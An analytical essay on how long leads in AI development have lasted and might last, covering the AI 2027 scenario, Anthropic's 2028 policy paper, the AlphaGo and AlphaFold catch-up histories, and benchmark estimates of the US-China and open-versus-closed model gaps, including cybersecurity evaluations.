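In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published a detailed scenario with four co-authors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI.

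OpenBrain builds its lead by training models to help with AI research. The scenario measures the effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, and 4 in March 2027, when it has fully automated coding.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress, while growth in computing power supplies the rest. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress 25% faster, equivalent to fifteen months of progress in a year. Over that year, a rival with no AI help would fall three more months behind. At a multiplier of 4, it would fall eighteen more months behind (arithmetic from the scenario's figures). These are upper limits, since competitors in the scenario also have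 AI assistants. Even at these limits, the early multipliers widen a lead slowly, and most of the effect would come after AI systems had taken over much of the work.

OpenBrain's lead over China is even shorter. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of its best model in less than two hours. DeepCent no longer has to invent what OpenBrain invented, though it still has less computing power and has to get the stolen model running efficiently.

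The scenario's dates are a weak test of its argument, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year and thought events in that year might plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The claim about the lead is easier to check, because it would be wrong if AI research assistants became powerful and no company moved ahead of the others.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an early review on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, and that it was very wrong to treat one company as more than three months ahead. The reviewer expected followers to keep benefiting from the leader's work through staff changing employers, published research, conversations at parties and spying. One of the scenario's creators replied that he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised. He still expected one company to be a couple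 of months ahead again within a few years, because unusually close races tend not to stay that way. That lead would be shorter than the scenario's 3 to 9 months, and his prediction assumes that the industry normally has a clear leader, which the reviewer doubted.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May 2026, gives the most specific forecast of a lead between countries. It describes two scenarios for 2028:

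- In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. China does not get the abilities of a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.
- In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheaper systems abroad, which makes up for the remaining gap.

Anthropic thinks policy will decide between them. American export controls already limit sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic wants the government to enforce them more strictly and close the loopholes. It also wants action against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

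In this forecast, a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements to its algorithms, and this process speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

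The second scenario is close to a continuation of the present, since Anthropic itself claims only that the American lead is "at least several months". The first would require the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured to grow by a factor of about two to three and a half. If the United States adopted the measures and Chinese models were still only a few months behind in 2028, Anthropic's mechanism would be wrong, or much weaker than the company thinks. If the government did not adopt them, a small gap would not be evidence for or against the mechanism.

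Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because they would hold back companies it competes with. Its claim is also more modest than the one in its 2023 deck. It now expects a long contest with no fixed end, and a lead of one or two years that depends on government action.

### Whether policy can count on a lead

By 2025 the expectation of a lasting lead had also entered arguments about regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) describes a common view in Washington, with a parallel in Beijing, that governments should put off safety rules until they have won the AI race. He argues that this view depends on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed now will produce a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close. He says its supporters cite the enormous cost of data centres, export controls and the difficulty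 customers have in switching from an AI system built into their software.

Abiri thinks the record contradicts these forecasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China over this period, and American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication, leaks and researchers moving between employers and countries. He concludes that governments would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

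His figures show that money and chips did not prevent convergence in those thirteen months. They are weaker evidence about abilities that matter for security, because Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, and two models that users like about equally can differ a good deal on long or difficult tasks.

People who hold the assumption can answer, as Anthropic's paper does, that China stayed close because the export controls leaked. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South East Asian data centres, which the controls do not cover. On this view, better enforcement would widen the gap. But smuggling cannot explain why the leading American companies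 have stayed close to each other, since all of them can buy the chips legally. Some of the causes on Abiri's list, such as staff changing jobs, would continue even under the strictest export controls.

The other answer is that this record predates automated AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticizes the idea of an AI race but finds it plausible that AI will at some point be able to secure the leader's advantage indefinitely. Under this answer, Abiri's evidence doesn't count against the assumption, but no evidence supports it either. A government that relied on it would be giving up safety rules now for an effect that nobody has yet observed.

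Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree about both how long a lead would last and how much a country could do during it.

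## Single teams that did lead: AlphaGo and AlphaFold

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, has more than once been far ahead of every other team in a field. Its program AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and its AlphaFold systems transformed the prediction of protein shapes. Other teams later built systems of similar strength, so we can roughly estimate how long these leads lasted. The estimate depends on whether we count from when DeepMind demonstrated a system or from when it published the method. If a company keeps its method secret, its rivals have only the demonstration to work from.

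### AlphaGo and Fine Art

The search methods that beat the world chess champion in 1997 worked poorly for Go, because a player can have more than 300 possible moves and a game can last for hundreds of turns. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead mainly along the promising lines. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in private. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced the result and published a paper on the method. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

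On 28 January, the day after the announcement, a vice-president of the Chinese internet company Tencent asked one of his engineers, Liu Yongsheng, whether he could build a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and asked for time to read. The technology news site Synced (2017) interviewed him a year later and described the project's progress. At its first demonstration, in early March 2016, the program, later called Fine Art, played like an intermediate amateur. By the end of June it was stronger than most strong amateurs, and on 23 August it beat a professional for the first time. In November it won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and won five of six against Park Junghwan, the top player in South Korea. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

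Fine Art played these games on Tencent's own Go website, so they are weaker evidence than a formal match. But in March 2017 it won the Computer Go UEC Cup in Tokyo, an annual tournament for Go programs, with eleven straight wins. DeepMind reportedly declined an invitation to enter AlphaGo in the tournament.

Thirteen people built Fine Art. Liu said that its architecture more or less followed DeepMind's paper and that it ran on less hardware than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo. The team added its own methods for generating training games. A small team using a published design had reached the level of the champions about eleven months after the Lee Sedol match.

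By then AlphaGo was much stronger. At the start of 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, had beaten leading professionals online under a pseudonym, and in May it beat Ke Jie 3–0. DeepMind compared its versions by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference *d* between two players predicts the stronger one's share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) rates the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3,700 and Master at about 4,800. By the Elo formula, a gap of 1,100 points means that Master would lose about two games in a thousand to the earlier version. The American Go Association reported that during the Ke Jie match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo played at around the level of a ninth-dan professional, the highest human rank. Fine Art had caught up with the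 2016 AlphaGo but probably not with the 2017 version.

DeepMind then stopped competing. On the last day of the match, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the team would turn to scientific problems. They promised one more paper, which they hoped other developers would use to build strong programs of their own.

### AlphaGo Zero and its copies

A paper published on 18 October 2017 described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. It started from random moves and played against itself, and its network learned to predict the moves its search preferred and the eventual winner. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than Master.

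A week later the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open program based on the same method, and asked volunteers to supply the computing power to train it. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) says that attempts to copy the first AlphaGo had failed because few people could obtain hundreds of thousands of expert games, and that AlphaGo Zero removed this obstacle. That may have been true for volunteers, but Tencent's Fine Art is a clear counterexample among companies, because Tencent ran one of China's largest Go websites and could train on human games.

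Fine Art had improved too. On 17 January 2018 it beat Ke Jie even though he started with two extra stones, a large head start for a player of his strength. According to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*, it had won 30 of 34 such games against professionals since an upgrade a week earlier. AlphaGo never gave Ke Jie a handicap in public, so these results do not show whether Fine Art had reached Master's level, but they make it plausible that it had, eight months after AlphaGo's last match.

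The best-documented copy of AlphaGo Zero came from Facebook, whose earlier Go program, Darkforest, was runner-up at the UEC Cup in 2016. Its researchers set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in early 2018 and released their code and trained model on 2 May (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). By then the model had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The record later grew to 20–0. The program took 50 seconds per move on a single graphics chip, while the professionals had unlimited time and extra pay for winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that 20 straight wins support only a win rate of at least 83% at the usual level of statistical confidence.

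Facebook's team could not test its program against AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had published neither the code nor the trained networks. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the program as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks, which had 20 blocks of layers. Tian and colleagues do not claim to have matched the 40-block network, which had DeepMind's highest estimated rating, 5,185. Facebook's copy of DeepMind's second-best system came about six and a half months after DeepMind published the method.

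Reproducing DeepMind's work also took experiments, because its papers left out several settings, such as the constant that controls how much the search explores unfamiliar moves. Facebook used 2,000 graphics chips to generate training games, compared with the 5,000 specialised chips that DeepMind used for AlphaZero, a simpler successor to AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's model took nine days to become superhuman.

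Training a strong Go program soon took much less computation. In February 2019 David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo, trained on his employer's machines. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo and won about 62% of 400 games against it.

Go programs have long been ordinary software. Sixth Tone (2018) reported that Fine Art became the official training program of China's national team in 2018. KataGo is free and its developers still update it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists ELF OpenGo, the Leela Zero family of programs and Tencent's PhoenixGo among open software for students.

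### AlphaFold 1 and 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. It uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so teams cannot look up the answers.

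DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018, at CASP13, and won the hardest category, for proteins with no similar known structure to use as a guide. AlphaFold produced accurate shapes for 24 of 43 protein sections, and the next best team produced 14. This lead did not last long. By January 2020, when DeepMind published the full method, a university team that included David Baker's laboratory in Seattle had published trRosetta, which did better than AlphaFold on the CASP13 proteins. The comparison somewhat favours trRosetta, because its makers could study those proteins after the contest, whereas AlphaFold had predicted them without seeing their structures.

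In 2020, DeepMind entered a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, in the CASP14 contest. Its median score on the contest's main 100-point scale was 92.4, and scientists regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom), compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

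DeepMind announced these results on 30 November 2020 and published the details on 15 July 2021. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this interval as a case study in copying. During that time, Baker's group knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences and used attention, the mechanism behind language models, but did not know the exact architecture or the training methods. The group's system, RoseTTAFold, appeared on the same day as DeepMind's paper. By Epoch AI's reading of a published chart, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90 on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the true one.

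RoseTTAFold shows that a good team could get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven and a half months without the published method. Matching it took longer and required the published paper. In 2022 academics led by a group at Columbia University released OpenFold, an open reproduction trained from scratch to about AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The same year Meta presented ESMFold, which replaced the search for related sequences with a language model trained on proteins. ESMFold was generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster, which allowed Meta to predict more than 600 million structures.

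DeepMind gave away much of the value of its lead. It released AlphaFold 2's code with the paper and built a public database that now covers 200 million proteins. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that more than three million researchers use it. He and his colleague John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

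### AlphaFold 3, with the code held back

AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs, which made it more useful to drug companies. DeepMind published a description in May 2024 but withheld the code and offered only a website with usage limits. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported that it placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77% of test cases, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which they said matched AlphaFold 3. Companies could use Boltz-1 freely. DeepMind published its own code that month but restricted the trained parameters to academic use.

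Holding back the code therefore gained DeepMind a few months. The paper explained the method in detail, and much of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined over decades. In 2025 the Boltz team released a second open model that also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target, an ability AlphaFold 3 did not have.

### How long the leads lasted

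The table shows the time, in rounded months, until the first roughly comparable rival appeared. The last column marks cases where it is doubtful that the rival was equal.

| Leading system | Shown | Method published | Rival | Months from showing | Months from publication | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | Jan 2016 | Jan 2016 | Fine Art, Aug 2016 | 7 | 7 | First win over a professional |
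| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | Mar 2016 | Jan 2016 | Fine Art, Feb 2017 | 11 | 13 | About 90% against champions, online |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | Oct 2017 | Fine Art, Jan 2018 | 12 | 3 | Plausible, never tested |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | Oct 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Smaller network only |
| AlphaFold 1 | Dec 2018 | Jan 2020 | trRosetta, Jan 2020 | 13 | 0 | Better, but not in a blind test |
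| AlphaFold 2 | Nov 2020 | Jul 2021 | RoseTTAFold, Jul 2021 | 7.5 | 0 | About 80 against 90 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Nov 2020 | Jul 2021 | OpenFold, mid-2022 | about 19 | about 11 | Close |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | May 2024 | Chai-1, Sep 2024 | 4 | 4 | Close on one main test |

Only AlphaFold 2 stayed clearly ahead for more than about a year. Its rivals were academic groups without a large company's resources, and they had no full description of the method for the first seven and a half months.

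Each lead began with a new method and a small team of specialists working on one problem. DeepMind credited 17 people with AlphaGo Zero. Computing power mattered in Go, where even Facebook needed thousands of chips, but much less for proteins. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly twice as many as RoseTTAFold and about one twenty-thousandth as many as GPT-5.

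Publication did much to end the leads, but rivals started before they had the details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one had shown it was possible. Tencent's manager sent his message the day after DeepMind's announcement. Fortune (2016) reported that a Chinese team was already planning, two weeks after the Lee Sedol match, to challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year.

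### What carries over to general-purpose models

AlphaGo Zero, a simple program, went from random to superhuman play in three days, and Yudkowsky soon cited it as evidence for the sudden takeoff he had predicted. Its nearest documented copy was more than six months behind, so by Bostrom's test the leader had finished long before the follower began. But the lead gave DeepMind no way to stop anyone else, and Facebook's program later made the same progress in nine days. The gap between the two teams came from the time needed to develop the method, which the three-day training run does not include.

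The systems also did nothing to speed up their makers' research at the time. A program that plays Go better cannot design a better program, so there was none of the feedback that Bostrom's equation describes. Some feedback came much later and indirectly. Hassabis traces AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, to AlphaGo's approach. AlphaEvolve has found a faster way to multiply certain matrices, and matrix multiplication is the basic operation in neural networks. But DeepMind's long experience with self-play and search did not keep it ahead in general-purpose AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem step by step.

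Another difference is money. DeepMind could abandon its lead in Go because there was little to earn from it, and nobody knows how far ahead it would be if it had continued. A company earning billions from a general-purpose model has a strong reason to keep going. But that revenue also attracts more and richer rivals than DeepMind faced in Go or protein structure, which should make leads shorter. GPT-4's lead of about a year was near the top of the range in the table.

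Secrecy and computing power are the strongest reasons to expect longer leads in general-purpose AI. Today's leading companies publish far less about their methods than DeepMind did. Of the cases here, RoseTTAFold is the most similar to the position of their followers, because its makers worked from a sketch of AlphaFold 2's method and did not match its performance. They used about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute, whereas many followers in general-purpose AI have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a gap that large.

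## How far apart AI developers have been since GPT-4

DeepMind's rivals in Go and protein structure took between four months and about a year and a half to catch up. There is much more data on general-purpose models, because many companies release them and several organisations score them on the same tests. But in the last three months of 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight and Chinese models trailed the best American ones still ranged from about two to nine months. Much of that range comes from which tests analysts choose and how they convert scores into time.

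### Company against company

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for roughly a year no other model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the top place 17 times, including times when a company beat its own earlier model.

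Counting by company gives a different result. The table shows which company ranked first over time in scores published by Epoch AI and others, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Company in first place | From | Until | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
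| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | o3, GPT-5 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Google DeepMind | 19 Feb 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 96 | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

Anthropic ended the last of these runs with Claude Fable 5, which scores 160 according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). Until then, OpenAI had been first for more than 90% of the 21 months.

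Some of these leads are too small to mean much. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 against 147.3 for o3. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model on 5 February 2026, and the two scores are 0.6 points apart. Epoch re-estimates every score when new results arrive, which can reverse the order. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the May 2026 data GPT-5.2 is ahead by 0.3. On the older figures, Google DeepMind would have kept first place until February 2026.

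A company can also stay first for years with rivals three months behind, as long as it releases each new model before they match the last one. OpenAI led for seven months in 2025, but Google DeepMind passed GPT-5 within 103 days of its release, and six days later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within about a tenth of a point of it. Bostrom compares a lead with the length of a takeoff, so his comparison depends on how many months behind the nearest rival is. By that measure, no company since GPT-4 has been more than a few months ahead.

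### Matching release dates at equal scores

Most estimates of a lag match release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the method as a formula:

gap = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the release date of an open-weight model, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. The post uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the formula does not include this nine-point gap.

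Epoch AI uses a more elaborate version, which it applied to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score available on that day.
2. Look back along the record of the best scores and find the last day on which the best model was not clearly better than this open one.
3. Count the days since then.
4. Average the results over the whole period.

The average was four months. On the same days, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model of any kind. An earlier calculation by Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months and about 7 points.

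The two parts of the newer result seem to contradict each other. The frontier gains about 15 points a year, so 8 points should take 6.4 months (8/15 × 12), or nearly seven months at Epoch's other estimate of 14 points a year. Epoch compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one when the closed model is "not clearly better". To allow for error, it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and re-estimates every model's score each time. The open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these re-estimates, even if it is behind in the rest. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

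The measured gap for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on this rule. The model scores 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so the gap at release was five months under the strict rule. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range overlaps heavily with those of the closed models released in late 2025. If the generous rule counts it as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which led until 5 February 2026, the gap is about two and a half months.

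The strict figure of six months is still slightly shorter than the 6.4 to 6.9 months that the trend implies, probably in part because scores move in steps. The strict count starts on the day before a clearly better model came out, but a smooth trend line would have reached the follower's score earlier.

Both rules are valid, but the generous one gives the shortest lag that the data do not rule out, while the strict one gives a best estimate. The strict rule is therefore the one to compare with a pace in points per year. The figure of three months to October 2025 has the same problem, since 7 points is more than five months of progress at the recent pace and well over that at the slower pace of 2023.

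### The United States and China

Epoch AI used almost the same procedure to estimate the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models, but treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest after GPT-4, because no Chinese company had a better model until May 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release in April 2025. It scored about one point higher in Epoch's later data.

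A seven-month lag for Chinese models and a three-month lag for open-weight models seem inconsistent, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Different allowances for error explain part of the gap between the two estimates. The rest is probably because Meta published the strongest open-weight models early in the period. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared closed models with all open models and with Chinese open models only. The results were almost identical from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but before that the Chinese lag was notably longer.

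### Trend lines, and one model with six lags

Matching release dates gives only a rough measure of the lag when companies release models weeks or months apart, because a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Counting from the leader's model just below the follower's score gives a longer lag, and counting from the one just above gives a shorter lag. An analyst can also fit a smooth line to each side's best scores over time and measure the time between the lines at the same score. scaling01 prefers this method because it does not depend on the date of any single release, but accepts that it would hide a sudden change of pace, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

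Lags can also be measured in two ways. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast. The two are equal if both developers progress at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader is progressing faster.

Each of these methods gives a different lag for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. All but one of the figures in the table are from scaling01. The other is from Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who tracks open-weight models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports his results.

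| Method | Scores | Lag of Kimi K3 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two nearest closed releases | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Fitted trend lines | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.9 |
| Date of the matching closed model | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, version 1 | 3.1 (95 days) |
| Between the two nearest American releases | ECI (provisional) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
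| Fitted trend lines | ECI (provisional) | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, to reach Claude Mythos Preview | ECI (estimated) | 11 |

Epoch had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the first results by Epoch and by Moonshot itself. The last line of the table also uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

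The measured gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of method. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Kimi K3 is good at these. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity or reasoning over long documents. Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 matched American models at coding but was months behind overall.

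*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, another short forum post, also found that the two indexes diverge. The lag of open models seems to collapse in the most recent months on the Artificial Analysis scores but not on the ECI. A commenter replied, however, that Epoch's own published lag was close to the Artificial Analysis one. Epoch's generous 5% rule probably explains part of the agreement.

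### Percentages on a leaderboard

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. The Chatbot Arena percentages that Abiri cited come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and the latest was an American lead of 1.7%. Arena scores are on an Elo-type scale like the one DeepMind used for AlphaGo, and percentages of such a scale mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. At a score of about 1,400, a 1.7% lead is about 24 points, and by the Elo formula users would prefer the leading model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1% without changing users' preferences.

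In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea reported that the best Chinese models were 3% behind the best American ones on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, and that this was the smallest gap on record. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The gap had been 9% in May and 6% in June, and TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* put the average for the preceding 12 months at 10% to 15%.

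LiveBench scores have a meaningful zero, but the 3% gap between the two models' scores looks larger when measured in errors. The DeepSeek model loses 18.9 points out of 100 and the Anthropic model loses 16.6, so the DeepSeek model makes about 14% more errors. The 3% figure also doesn't show how many months ago an American model last scored 81.1. As the leading models approach the maximum score, the percentage gap has to shrink even if the lag in months stays the same.

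Benchmarks that nearly every model has solved are *saturated*. The technology analyst firm RedMonk (2026) considers them useless for comparing current models but useful as a history of how open models caught up. Once a follower reaches the top score, the measured gap is zero, even if it got there two years after the leader.

An average can also hide a large gap. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced in its first report on open-source AI that the gap between open and closed models had "narrowed to just 3%". The same report includes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, on which the best open model failed nearly twice as often as GPT-5.5, scoring 67.9% against 83.4%, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. For this reason Nathan Lambert, who helps to build the open Olmo models, argues against averaging test results in his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks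 it more likely that the Artificial Analysis index somewhat misrepresents the frontier than that open models are closer than ever.

Measuring the gap between developers as a percentage can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it in months. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. Both can be true if the gap in benchmark scores is shrinking, but people often take "catching up" to mean that the gap has nearly gone.

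### The gap in hacking ability

Overall indexes mix abilities that matter little for security with a few, such as hacking, that matter a great deal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

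On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gaps were wider on the longer tests. In "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than DeepSeek's model. AISI treats these results as less reliable because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall as much from difficulty sustaining a long task as from a lack of hacking skill.

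AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. It warns that the gap may not keep narrowing. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and no open model it has tested comes near them.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar judgement about the same Chinese model. It assessed GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI applied its index method to cybersecurity tests alone, and its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, but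 Epoch and AISI used different tests and models, so it is weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

Lags of this kind also don't account for price. According to AISI, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may care more about price than about a few months' difference in capability.

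### What makes the gap look smaller or larger than it is

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and may train their models on similar ones, or fail to remove the questions themselves from the training data. *How far behind are open models* measured this effect using nine public and eight private benchmarks. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recorded the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap on both kinds of test was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

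This is the best evidence that scores on public tests make open models look better than they are, though the comparison is imperfect. The private and public tests also differ in subject, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private. A few of the private tests are not fully secret, and many scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves. The post speculates that the gap on real work is probably larger still, since closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and less reason to chase benchmark scores.

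Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their best ones. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, which the company announced six weeks later. Scaling01 estimates the announced model's score at 161 by converting Anthropic's own figures to Epoch's scale. The best public model on 24 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. If the internal version was already as good as the announced one, which is uncertain, Anthropic was more than three months of ordinary progress ahead of anything its competitors had released. Competitors presumably had unreleased models too, so this does not establish a lead over them.

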